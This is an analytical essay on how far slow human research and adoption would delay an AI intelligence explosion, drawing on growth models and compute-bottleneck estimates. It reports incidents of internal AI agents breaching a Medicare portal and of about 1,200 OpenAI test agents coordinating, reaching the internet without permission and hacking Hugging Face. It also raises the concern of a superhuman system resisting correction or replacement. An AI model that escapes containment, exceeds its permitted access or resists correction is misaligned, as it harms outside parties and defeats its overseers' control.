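Society has already had plenty of warning. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and Vinge did so again in 1993, yet in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse still found remarkably few important decision-makers who took the possibility seriously. Yudkowsky points out that governments didn't hurry during the pandemic even with people dying, which suggests that disbelief isn't the only problem. Another ten years might pass with just as little response.

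Most of those decades were less useful, though, because legislators in 1975 had no advanced AI to inspect and little idea of what a law should cover. They became more active once capable systems existed. In 2025 California and New York passed laws on the transparency and safety of advanced AI, and the European Commission published a code of practice for it. Chan and colleagues find that the current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure. So people have used some of the time, but the rules are still weak on companies' internal AI. The next problems are likely to appear there, as when an internal agent broke into the Medicare portal.

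A slower pace would help even a society that acts only after something has gone wrong, because AI would change less between the incident and the response. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before. If a government took a year to turn an incident into a law, the tasks AI systems can complete would by then be about sixteen times as long at the recent rate, or about three times as long at the earlier rate.

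Society can adapt by learning from early incidents only if it can recover from them. Lermen worries that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong aims could resist correction and prevent people from replacing it. Learning from mistakes would then no longer work, however slow progress had been before that.

### Whether slow deployment already provides the time

A different reply is that nobody needs to slow AI research, because society takes so long to adopt what the research produces. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and restated it in the guide. They argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, and that many steps separate a more capable model from any large effect on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. In their view, each step gives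 people a chance to steer what happens, so the speed of capability improvements is less of a worry.

They distinguish between people having access to a tool and using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Software development is a good test of this view because programmers adopted AI early and the steps from writing code to releasing a product are easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (recorded batches of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number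 of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of newly launched apps didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so neither replaces the other well. If the two started out equally important at a stage of the work, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

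The study supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects reach the public slowly. A very large increase in what AI could produce had led to a modest increase in what companies released and no visible increase in what people used. However, the study covers only one industry, and the figures could change as AI takes over more of the reviewing. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which matters here because AI companies do their research with internal tools.

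Slow deployment protects society only from risks that begin with deployment. The Medicare breach affected outsiders before any product reached customers, and so did a more serious incident that Chan and colleagues describe. OpenAI had set about 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

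Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to think such risks will stay fairly narrow. He argues that an AI system that improved itself in isolation would learn to score well on benchmarks without becoming much better at anything outside the laboratory. It would need data from real use to do that, and such data arrives only as fast as people deploy the system. This argument is plausible for medicine or diplomacy but less reassuring for hacking, where a system can find out within seconds whether an attack has worked.

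Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control as well as slow deployment. They think people can keep AI systems under control without solving alignment, and that this doesn't look especially hard. The Hugging Face incident counts against the claim that control looks easy enough, since the agents escaped from a test that was supposed to contain them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect their argument to hold even if AI begins to improve itself, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

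Slow adoption can also leave defenders behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2025 British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the general public. An attacker needs only one working copy of a new system, but a government that wants to use it for defense has to buy the system, approve it for secret material and train its staff. If that takes three years, the attacker has a three-year lead.

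## The case that people and experiments go on limiting the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the delay to causes outside the laboratory, but other writers expect delays inside it as well. These writers think AI will take over research gradually, that people will keep doing some of the work for a long time, and that even automated researchers will have to wait for experiments to finish. If they are right, there may be no single moment when the speed of human research stops mattering.

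### Handing over research task by task

Cotra thinks the two-phase picture is too all-or-nothing because researchers start handing work to AI long before any superintelligence exists. In the GPT-4 era, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that researchers were already giving language models simple coding tasks. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one of them put off coding until it came back. Each generation of models can take on more of the work, which helps researchers build the next one sooner.

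Suppose people working alone would need four years for each of five generations of models, or 20 years in all. If each generation makes the next wait a quarter shorter than the last, the waits shrink from four years to about 15 months, and the fifth generation arrives after about 12 years. That generation might be the first that can do research without human help, but progress would already have been speeding up for eight years.

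Cotra doesn't think this rules out an intelligence explosion. The process could still end much as Good imagined, with a research community made up entirely of AI systems working at an inhuman pace. Cotra leaves open how much of the acceleration would come before that point and how much after. People would still be involved during any earlier acceleration and could see it happening, so society would get a clearer warning. But that acceleration would also bring every milestone forward, so society would have fewer years before each one.

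### The last human tasks

Even a small amount of human work can hold up a project that AI has otherwise automated. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the size of the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Take a project that needs 100 days, 95 of which AI can speed up. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, which is about seven times faster. If AI does its part instantly, five days of human work remain, and the project goes 20 times faster. Faster AI can't exceed that limit unless it also takes on more of the work. If AI can speed up 99% of the work, the limit rises to 100 times, and at 100% there is no limit.

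Human speed therefore matters more, in proportion, as automation proceeds. Suppose the people in this example take ten days for their part instead of five. Before automation, that would have stretched the project from 100 days to 105. Once AI does everything else instantly, the same delay doubles the project's length. Human speed would matter most just before people handed over the last task, after which it would stop mattering. Bostrom's equation gives nearly the opposite result when human and machine labour simply add together, because the human part then becomes insignificant well before full automation.

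Amdahl's law probably sets the limit too low. People who no longer write code can move to the tasks that remain, and plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, as when thorough automated testing leaves a human reviewer less to check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit that allows for both:

maximum research capacity = *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

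If AI automates 95% of research tasks, the maximum increase in research capacity depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is zero, work on one task cannot replace work on another, and capacity can reach at most 20 times its original level, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 400 times. Demirer and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.25 between AI output and human effort in ordinary software development, which would give a maximum of about 54 times, though their estimate is only a rough guide to AI research.

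For any σ below 1, the maximum capacity is proportional to *L*. A company with half as many researchers, or the same number working half as fast, can reach only half the capacity, however many machines it runs. So as long as people still do some of the tasks and machines are plentiful, research capacity changes in proportion to how fast people work.

Research tasks that need judgement will probably be the last to be automated. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought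 the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can easily produce many of both.

Opinions differed most between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 participants dismissed recursive self-improvement outright, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but their employers depend on investors who like to hear about rapid progress. Academics have watched AI fall short of what was promised for decades, and some said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the participants through personal contacts, so these counts are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general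 think.

One professor in the study expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". The incentive grows as automation proceeds, because each remaining human task keeps a company further below the speed it could otherwise reach. A task may stay with people because AI can't do it, or because a law or a cautious manager requires a person to do it. Tasks kept by such a requirement could stay with people longer, if competitors accept the same rule.

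### Why more agents may help less and less

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects human judgement to remain a limit for some years. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI. But he thinks each round of improvement loses something to friction, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

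Part of the friction comes from the kind of research that AI can automate. An agent can work on a single score as long as it has chips, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and improving one often damages another. Lambert says that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. He also remembers that AutoML, which was supposed to automate model design, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

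Running more agents also requires more tasks for them to do. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He also doesn't expect companies to let AI decide who gets compute worth billions of dollars, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

The argument about thinking up tasks is weaker if AI can divide up the work itself. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that communicated through a makeshift message board didn't need a person to plan each step, although their tests had a clear goal. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long, because agents built on similar models tend to have similar ideas. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier is consistent with his view, since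 he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. A second doubling of the pace in 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with linear progress.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that limits on doing research in parallel could slow progress even when no people are left in the process. Two teams that do the same research produce little more than one, so extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Some steps also have to happen in order. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

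Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for working in parallel improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, they don't limit progress. If they fall somewhat behind, an explosion still happens but takes longer, and if they fall far enough behind, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. Hardly anyone has measured this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start repeating each other's work.

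### Skills that nobody has written down

AI may also need human experience that it can't get from existing text. Tom Reed, who argued earlier that a system improving itself in isolation would mostly get better at benchmarks, thinks AI research depends on such experience too. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he points out that research requires many skills people learn on the job, from designing experiments to running huge clusters of chips. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described each action aloud, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail.

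Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replies that AI could learn to need far less data. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. However, the teenager also has more than 15 years of experience with roads, objects and other people. The example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would work out how to achieve it within months. If they didn't, the speed at which human experts work, explain and correct would keep limiting AI's progress, even in areas with plenty of compute.

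### Waiting for experiments

Even if AI could do every human task in AI research, it would still have to test its ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new method will produce a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several uses for which compute could run short: experiments, running the AI researchers, and training the finished models. Money is unlikely to solve the problem quickly. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites an estimate that staff account for only 18% of the cost of training a leading model, so even if automated staff cost nothing, only that share of the budget would become available for more hardware.

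Unlike a shortage of human judgement, a shortage of compute would slow even fully automated research. The pace would then depend on how fast people build hardware rather than on the speed of human researchers.

In March 2024, Leibowich and colleagues asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much this limit would matter. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports the interviews, describes a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, all equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The company has enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training grows only as fast as in recent years. Three of the researchers estimated how long ten years' worth of progress would take. The other two, the second and third researchers, gave figures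 only for five and 60 years' worth respectively. The table shows these estimates and the speed-up calculated from each.

| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
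| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Even the highest estimate is 45 times smaller than the increase in labour. The researchers disagreed about whether the gains would last. The fourth expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, then a marked slowdown. The fifth expected those three years to go only three times as fast and the later ones to go faster. They disagreed even more about how much the company could gain by setting better priorities, with estimates from 5% to as much as 100-fold.

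Most of the five interviewees named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for compute. These five people came from the interviewers' own professional networks and were guessing about something none of them had seen, so their answers can't settle the matter. Compute also came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues a year and a half later, while data came up in five. Some of those participants thought engineers could deal with the compute limit by building more, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth.

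### Whether more labour can make up for scarce compute

How much the compute limit matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from the past behaviour of AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, though not the full period for every company.

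Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' time. If companies respond by using a lot more compute per researcher, compute and researchers can probably replace each other fairly well. If companies hardly change the mix, they probably need both in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per researcher. An elasticity above 1 means plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute, so this result favours an intelligence explosion on existing hardware.

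The answer reverses if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. If a company can run three such experiments, and both its research compute and the compute needed to train the largest models grow tenfold, it can still run only three. Although each computation has become cheaper, the price of a useful experiment has risen faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra labour would then add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rose.

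Neither estimate is very reliable, and the second is especially doubtful. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies respond to having more or fewer of them. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The study does show that much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

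Some economists instead borrow figures from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson works out what such figures would imply for AI research. The table uses the same formula, gives labour and compute equal weight, and holds compute fixed. Each entry is the speed of software progress as a multiple of today's.

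| Research labour | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 3.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Davidson thinks the true value is probably between 0.83 and 1. Studies of other industries mostly cover small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, often only about twofold, and they consider the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster. He also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. That last argument rests on judgement, and several researchers interviewed by Leibowich and colleagues gave lower figures, although they were thinking of researchers at today's human level.

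At 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour would still bring a year's progress in about five weeks. Progress could therefore become too fast for ordinary lawmaking even under a hard compute limit, though it might not stay that fast, because the easy discoveries would run out sooner.

### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, argues that science already improves itself without runaway progress. Scientists use discoveries to make better instruments and computers, which help them make further discoveries. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he claims that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years.

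Chollet illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers in turn picked the best combination they could manage. On average, the first scored 801 points for importance, the second 310 and the third 246. He then applied the same pattern to an AI system that uses each discovery to speed up the next. Because the discoveries become less important, the system's progress slows towards zero unless it gets exponentially more resources. This conclusion follows largely from the model's assumptions that the stock of discoveries is limited and that their importance falls at a steady rate. Chollet said he had no data to test the model.

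In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet described science as perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI and said that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He also explained in the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that speeding up one part of a system just makes another part the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady rate, but he blamed human bureaucracies and the limits of human brains, which must learn everything from scratch each generation. The world economy is also full of bottlenecks and still grows exponentially, because people find ways around them. His best example of a machine doing without human help was AlphaGo Zero, which learned in three days to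 play the board game Go better than any person, without studying human games. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it, all of which is less true of AI research.

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in an intelligence explosion, made one concession that helps the sceptics. He thought that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use the same computers, progress might speed up only 50 times. He considered that plenty, and it would fit a decade of research into about ten weeks. But he still expected the need for experiments to cancel most of the gain from faster thinking.

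Chollet's history is better evidence about the effect of adding researchers than about the effect of making them faster or cleverer. It suggests that science has needed more and more effort to keep progressing at the same rate. Automation might supply that effort, but whether it could supply it fast enough depends on the returns to research effort.

### Ways around the limits

Daniel Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that automated researchers might need fewer large experiments than people do. A company with millions of automated researchers could check every experiment for errors before running it, watch it throughout, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and compare the result with everything else anyone had tried. How much this would help is uncertain. One researcher in Leibowich and colleagues' study thought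 that even nearly perfect experiments wouldn't be much better than those competent people already design, while another expected a gain of two to four times.

Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But predicting how a known method behaves at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works there. As one interviewee pointed out, training with human feedback may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 even though it works well on GPT-3. An automated company that relied only on small experiments might miss methods that work only on larger models.

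Better algorithms would also let experiments use less compute, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that the newest models would grow just as fast as algorithms improve, leaving the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Davidson answers that this number has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the compute limit, in which extra labour achieves nothing. It is weaker against a milder version, because companies hired many more researchers during the same years, and the extra researchers may have partly made up for the fall in near-frontier experiments.

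Developers can also improve a model without training a new one. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on particular tasks), write better instructions for it, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task in steps. These methods need much less compute than training from scratch, and Eth and Davidson think developers might also learn to modify parts of an existing model directly. If these gains ran out, training runs would still have to get shorter for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient. A company could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more powerful. Repeating this would steadily reduce the generation time, and Ord considers that reduction essential for the most explosive kinds of growth.

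Davidson stresses that only one of these routes has to work. But Eth and Davidson concede that the workarounds could slow progress, and that past researchers may have found easy improvements mainly because each new scale of hardware brought new problems to solve. With fixed hardware, those new problems would run out. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson roughly halve their estimate of the returns to research effort.

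Davidson estimates only a 10% to 40% chance of an intelligence explosion on existing hardware despite the compute limit. But he counts only a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year. A thousandfold gain in that time would not count, even though it would be much faster than the current improvement in software efficiency, which Eth and Davidson estimate at about fourfold a year.

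## How much of the human pace carries over into automated research

Estimates of the returns to research effort, including Eth and Davidson's, come from a growth model that economists first applied to whole economies. The same model helps to show how much of the human pace carries over once AI supplies all the research labour. Some causes of slow research disappear at that point and others remain, so we can infer little about the speed of automated research from slow progress in the past unless we know why it was slow.

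### The standard growth model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that the speed of technological progress depends on how much effort goes into research and how far the technology has already come. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this idea to software. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the equation is:

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

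*A* is the quality of the software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.5, a company that quadruples its researchers only doubles its pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional improvement per year:

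growth rate = *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. A company that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep hiring just to improve its software by the same percentage each year.

Full automation changes this, because research labour then grows in proportion to software quality. Writing this as *E* = *kA*, where *k* depends mainly on how many chips the company has, gives:

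growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises by itself as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, because the added labour doesn't make up for the growing difficulty. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. For example, if doubling all the research effort so far would make software four times as good, quality doubles twice and *r* is 2. Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 when λ equals β but usually has a different value. Below, *r* always means λ/β.

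The step from *A* to *E* is the weakest part. It works well when better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. When better software makes the researchers smarter instead, the step requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth, and Chan and colleagues admit that theirs is questionable.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) compares this kind of feedback to the growth of the human population. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. That acceleration has since ended, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* for AI must also drop below 1 eventually, because computers have physical limits.

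### From 17 months to 34

Chan and colleagues use the model to estimate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They use 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

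Nine doublings then take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If software improves half as fast in the same calculation, the first doubling takes nine months. Every later doubling also takes twice as long, and the total rises to about 34 months.

| Doubling | Length, fast start (months) | Total so far | Length, slow start (months) | Total so far |
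|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 21.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 28.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 1.7 | 32.0 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 1.0 | 34.3 |

If automated research starts at the human pace, slower human research slows the acceleration in exact proportion. This contradicts the claim that the human pace affects only the date. In this example, the effect is a delay of 17 months, which could be a lot of time for a government ready to use it. But it doesn't hold off very fast progress for long. After 34 months, the slow world is moving at half the speed the fast world had reached after 17, and it reaches that speed about two months later.

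The 17-month figure is unreliable as a forecast. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. The length of the acceleration also depends on the difference between λ and β, while *r* depends only on their ratio. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast, even with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

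The example also leaves out any jump in speed when automated researchers take over. It starts from today's pace, although by then a company that employs thousands of researchers might be running millions of automated ones. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports estimates that automating software research would at first make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and calls them very speculative. A jump of that size would cut the 17 months to between nine months and less than one. Whether the slow world would get a bigger jump than the fast one depends on why its progress had been slow.

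### Why the research was slow

None of the papers discussed here distinguishes the causes of slow research that would remain after automation from those that would not, but the distinction follows from the growth model, and much of the dispute seems to depend on it.

When AI supplies the labour, it removes any delay caused by having few researchers or by the speed of human thought. But if good ideas are hard to find, automated researchers face the same difficulty. They may get through ideas much faster than people did, but they still progress more slowly than they would if good ideas were easy to find.

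Suppose software quality doubles every 4.5 months under human researchers, and automation makes research five times as fast (an invented figure). The first automated doubling then takes 0.9 months. The table compares this with two cases in which people need nine months per doubling. All three cases have the same software and number of chips when AI takes over the research, and later doublings shorten as in Chan and colleagues' example.

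| Human research | Doubling time under people (months) | First doubling under AI (months) | Nine doublings under AI (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Slow because there are too few people | 9 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Slow because ideas are hard to find | 9 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Human research moves at the same pace in the last two cases, but the handover speeds it up by different amounts. If research was slow because people were scarce, progress becomes ten times as fast, and the earlier slowness has no further effect. If it was slow because the research is difficult, progress becomes only five times as fast, so everything afterwards takes twice as long as it would in the first case. The 34-month calculation therefore applies when difficulty is the cause, and it overstates the time available when the cause is a shortage of people.

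Delays from slow experiments carry over into automated research. Suppose two projects each take four months. In the first, people spend nearly all of that time thinking and writing code, and the experiment runs for a week. In the second, they spend a month preparing a training run that lasts three months. If AI did the human part almost instantly, the first project would take about a week and the second about three months.

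A shortage of chips also partly carries over. A company with half as many chips starts with half as many automated researchers, so its research goes about 71% as fast if λ is 0.5, and half as fast if λ is 1. Laws and company rules carry over if they also apply to automated research. A limit on hiring people would stop mattering at the handover, but a required safety review before each large training run would still matter as long as somebody enforced it.

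The two worlds in the earlier example, which take 5 and 30 years to reach the same system, start from the same point and face the same ideas, so the difficulty of ideas can't explain why one is slower. The slower world must have something like fewer people, less money, fewer chips or stricter rules. If the only difference is fewer people, those who say the human pace affects only the date are right about the speed of research after the handover.

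Forecasters can observe only one history of AI research, so they have to infer how much of its pace is due to the difficulty of the research. The evidence suggests that much of it is. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022, while software efficiency seems to have improved at a roughly steady rate. If ideas were not getting harder to find, this much hiring should have clearly sped up progress, unless most of the new staff were duplicating work or waiting for compute.

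### How uncertain the returns to research effort are

The arguments so far assume that automated research accelerates, which requires *r* to be above 1. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates an *r* of 1.07 from recent figures, in which the efficiency of running models improved about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

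Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort because nobody has a good count of the researchers. The table gives their results with 90% credible intervals, ranges that have a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. It also includes two estimates with 95% intervals. One is from *Efficiency vs Capability*. The other is for computer chess, where the data are best, and is cited in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

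| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in it. They measure research effort by counting papers about language, which misses ideas from other fields. The transformer, for instance, uses a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. If the effort they missed grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true *r* is higher than their estimate.

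Other problems could make the estimates of *r* too high. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years in which compute grew very quickly. Some software improvements, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the gain credited to researchers may have depended on new chips. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training became about three times as efficient each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96. They add that if labour grew while compute for experiments stayed fixed, all their estimates should fall to about a third of their value, which would put every central estimate below 1. Forethought,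 however, thinks *r* for software is around 1, possibly a little higher, even after allowing for limited compute.

A small change in *r* greatly changes the pace of progress. Suppose β stays at 1.01 but λ is 0.84, so *r* is 0.83, as in computer chess. Each doubling then takes about 12% longer than the one before, instead of 24% less time. Starting from 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 68 months rather than 17. An initial jump in the workforce could still bring a lot of progress in the first year after the handover, but progress would then slow.

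Nobody seems to know whether the true value is above or below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing for acceleration anyway, which is reasonable given how much of each interval lies above 1.

Hardware might help sustain the acceleration if software can't do so alone. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software alone would keep progress accelerating once AI has automated the work. It raises this to about 75% if AI also improves chip design, and to about 90% if AI and robots also build the chip factories. These are rough guesses that ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The routes that involve hardware would also be much slower.

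### Solomonoff's halving steps

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simpler model in 1985, which Ord describes. It uses Moore's law, the long-running trend for computers to double in speed at regular intervals. Suppose a doubling takes two years and AI takes over the engineers' work. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI engineers also think twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

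2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The whole process always takes twice as long as its first step. That step takes as long as it did when people did the work, so the human pace carries over completely. If people had needed six years instead of two to double the speed of computers, the whole process would take 12 years instead of four. But the added time shrinks with each step, from four years in the first to three months in the fifth.

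Solomonoff's model, like the 17-month calculation, assumes that AI starts at the speed people had reached. This makes sense if slow physical processes or hard ideas set the six-year pace. If a shortage of engineers set it, AI could fill that shortage immediately, and the first step would be much shorter than six years.

Ord points out that the halving steps leave out a good deal. Keeping Moore's law going has required more and more engineers and money, because each doubling was harder than the last. Factories also need time to start producing a new kind of chip, however quickly engineers design it. In the model, computers become infinitely fast after four years, which is impossible for real computers.

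### Why the length of each round matters

The standard growth model also reaches infinite speed. If the doublings in the 17-month example kept getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects this. Whatever would prevent it might also slow progress long before that point.

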